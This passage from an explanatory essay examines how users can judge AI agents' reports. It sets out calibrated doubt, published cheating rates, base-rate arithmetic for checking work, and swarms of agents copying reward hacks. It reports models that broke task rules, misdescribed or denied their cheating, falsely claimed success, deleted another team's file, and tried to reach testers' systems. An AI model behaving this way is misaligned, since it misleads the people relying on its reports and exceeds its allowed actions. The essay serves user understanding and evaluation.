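In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers less when the model wrote "I am not sure" and more when it wrote "I am sure". Longer explanations also shifted people's criterion towards belief, but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

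Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the hidden probability, such as "I am not sure" for an improbable answer. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt can therefore be useful if developers link them to how likely the model is to be wrong. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which have long been superseded, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But someone who has never checked how often a system's "I am sure" answers are correct still cannot know how far to trust them.

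Even well-chosen expressions of doubt concern whether an answer is right, not whether the system did the work it describes. A user can ask the system whether it did the work, but the reply is often unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about which methods they could use. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described forbidden actions as allowed, but this may have been a misunderstanding, and AISI does not use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive.

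Suppose that 4% of an agent's reports conceal cheating, that the agent denies it half the time when asked, and that it never admits to cheating it did not do. A denial then lowers the chance of cheating only from 4% to about 2%, while an admission confirms it. Asking is worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds, but a denial is a poor substitute for checking the work.

### Cheating rates as base rates

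The wording of a report reveals so little that the user has to rely heavily on how often the system's reports are false. No one publishes exactly that figure, but testers measure how often agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of up to 62.8% for other models.

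Suppose that checking a report takes 5 minutes and always reveals cheating, and that catching cheating at once saves the user 10 hours compared with missing it. By the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile if the chance of cheating is above about 0.8%, which is 5 minutes divided by 600. The table uses each model's cheating rate as the chance that a report conceals cheating.

| Model | Cheating rate | Expected loss per unchecked report | Worth a 5-minute check? |
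|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5 minutes | About even |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 25 minutes | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 48 minutes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5.1 hours | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6.3 hours | Yes |

Whether a user should check a report that "all tests pass" therefore depends on both the system that wrote it and the task. If unnoticed cheating wastes only one hour, the threshold rises to 8.3%, and the first three models' reports are not worth checking. If it wastes 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and the user should check them all.

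A quick, reliable check can make even the worst system in the table useful. If a task would take the programmer three hours by hand, it would take about two hours on average to use Gemini 3.8 Flash, check its report and redo the task whenever it cheated (5 minutes + 62.8% × 180 minutes). This assumes that the system does the work correctly when it doesn't cheat, and that cheating does no other damage. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. Confirming that there was more space would not have revealed the problem.

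### From a test result to a particular report

Gray Swan's rates are estimates from a limited number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is also 4.1%, and Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The programmer should check its reports at any rate in that range. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is too close to the threshold for the test to settle whether to check its reports, but a wrong choice would probably do little harm. Checking every one would waste two to three minutes per report if the true rate were 0.4%, and never checking would lose about seven minutes per report if it were 2%.

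A cheating rate only approximates the rate of false reports. It is too high when it includes cases where an agent cheats but discloses the cheating. It also leaves out honest errors, so a system that never cheats can still hand over faulty work.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely between tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models hacking exercises from a standard set called Cybench and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of Cybench records and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Some of the gap may arise because some audits counted all attempts and others only successful ones, and because the models and the methods of detecting cheating differed. NIST, the US standards agency, says its own figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

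Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in about 15% of all attempts, but in 37% of the attempts that looked successful. A user who reads that an agent succeeded should start from the 37% figure, because it counts only apparent successes.

The difficulty of the task matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent falsely reports success on 4% of the tasks it cannot do. The table shows the results for 1,000 easy tasks, of which it can do 95%, and 1,000 hard tasks, of which it can do 5%.

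| Tasks | True reports of success | False reports of success | Share of success reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Hard | 50 | 38 | 43% |

A surprising success therefore deserves a check even when the system's average record is good. If agents cheat more readily when they have no honest way to finish, the example probably understates how suspicious to be. AISI once made an exercise impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems.

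Evidence from ordinary use is plentiful, but it cannot show how often AI systems cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well for each incident. The reports also leave out cheating that users never noticed, and this cheating may do more harm because nobody corrects it.

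A rate can also be out of date within weeks. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. But a newer model can be worse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than the previous one in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting its own actions. A user who trusts a product because last month's version was reliable should check whether its model has changed.

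### Why a second copy is a poor witness

Users sometimes ask an AI system the same question twice, or have one copy of a model review another's work. Like a second video of the same event, a second opinion adds much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Two copies of a model have the same training, so they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge and to misread an instruction in the same way.

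Asking a second copy of a model the same question can expose some errors, but agreement between the copies gives little reassurance. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a second copy agrees with 95% of its right answers and repeats 70% of its mistakes. If the two agree, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 10% to 7.6%. Agreement from an equally accurate source that repeated only 5% of the model's mistakes would lower it to 0.6%. Disagreement between the copies is more informative, because it raises the chance that the first answer is wrong to 40%.

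A report from another company's model should be better evidence, but it may not be independent. In the test of disputed photographs described earlier, models from different developers often missed the same fakes. If the programmer runs a test personally, its output is better evidence still, because it doesn't come from a language model.

Agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when they could not see any teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but did not stop it. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's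 cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A user who catches one agent cheating should therefore check the work of every agent that could see what it did, even those with a good record. If ten agents report the same result from a shared workspace, they may all have copied the same cheat.

### What too much checking costs

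At GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate, checking 1,000 reports for 5 minutes each takes about 83 hours and catches 8 cases of cheating. If each case would have wasted 10 hours of the user's time, checking saves roughly as much time as it takes. If each would have wasted one hour, checking saves only 8 hours. AISI, which has to be sure of its results, reviews its models' work by hand and says that it produces reliable results more slowly because of the extra verification.

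People who doubt an answer but cannot check it may do worse than if they had accepted it. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%.

The participants' doubts had some basis, because the models were right about half the time overall and less often on the answers people rejected. But most participants were not experts, and their replacements were even less accurate. With a more accurate model, replacing answers on a vague suspicion would probably discard more correct ones. The doubts would have been more useful as a reason to look the answers up.

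A user can avoid many needless checks by learning how often a system cheats on their kind of work, but this also takes time. If the true rate were 0.83%, the threshold in the example, a user would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cheating in 360 randomly chosen reports. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below the threshold, a user would therefore have to check about 360 reports, which takes 30 hours, and find no cheating. They would have to repeat this for each new release. Few individuals would find this worthwhile, but a firm with 100 programmers could do it in a day by having each of them check four reports.
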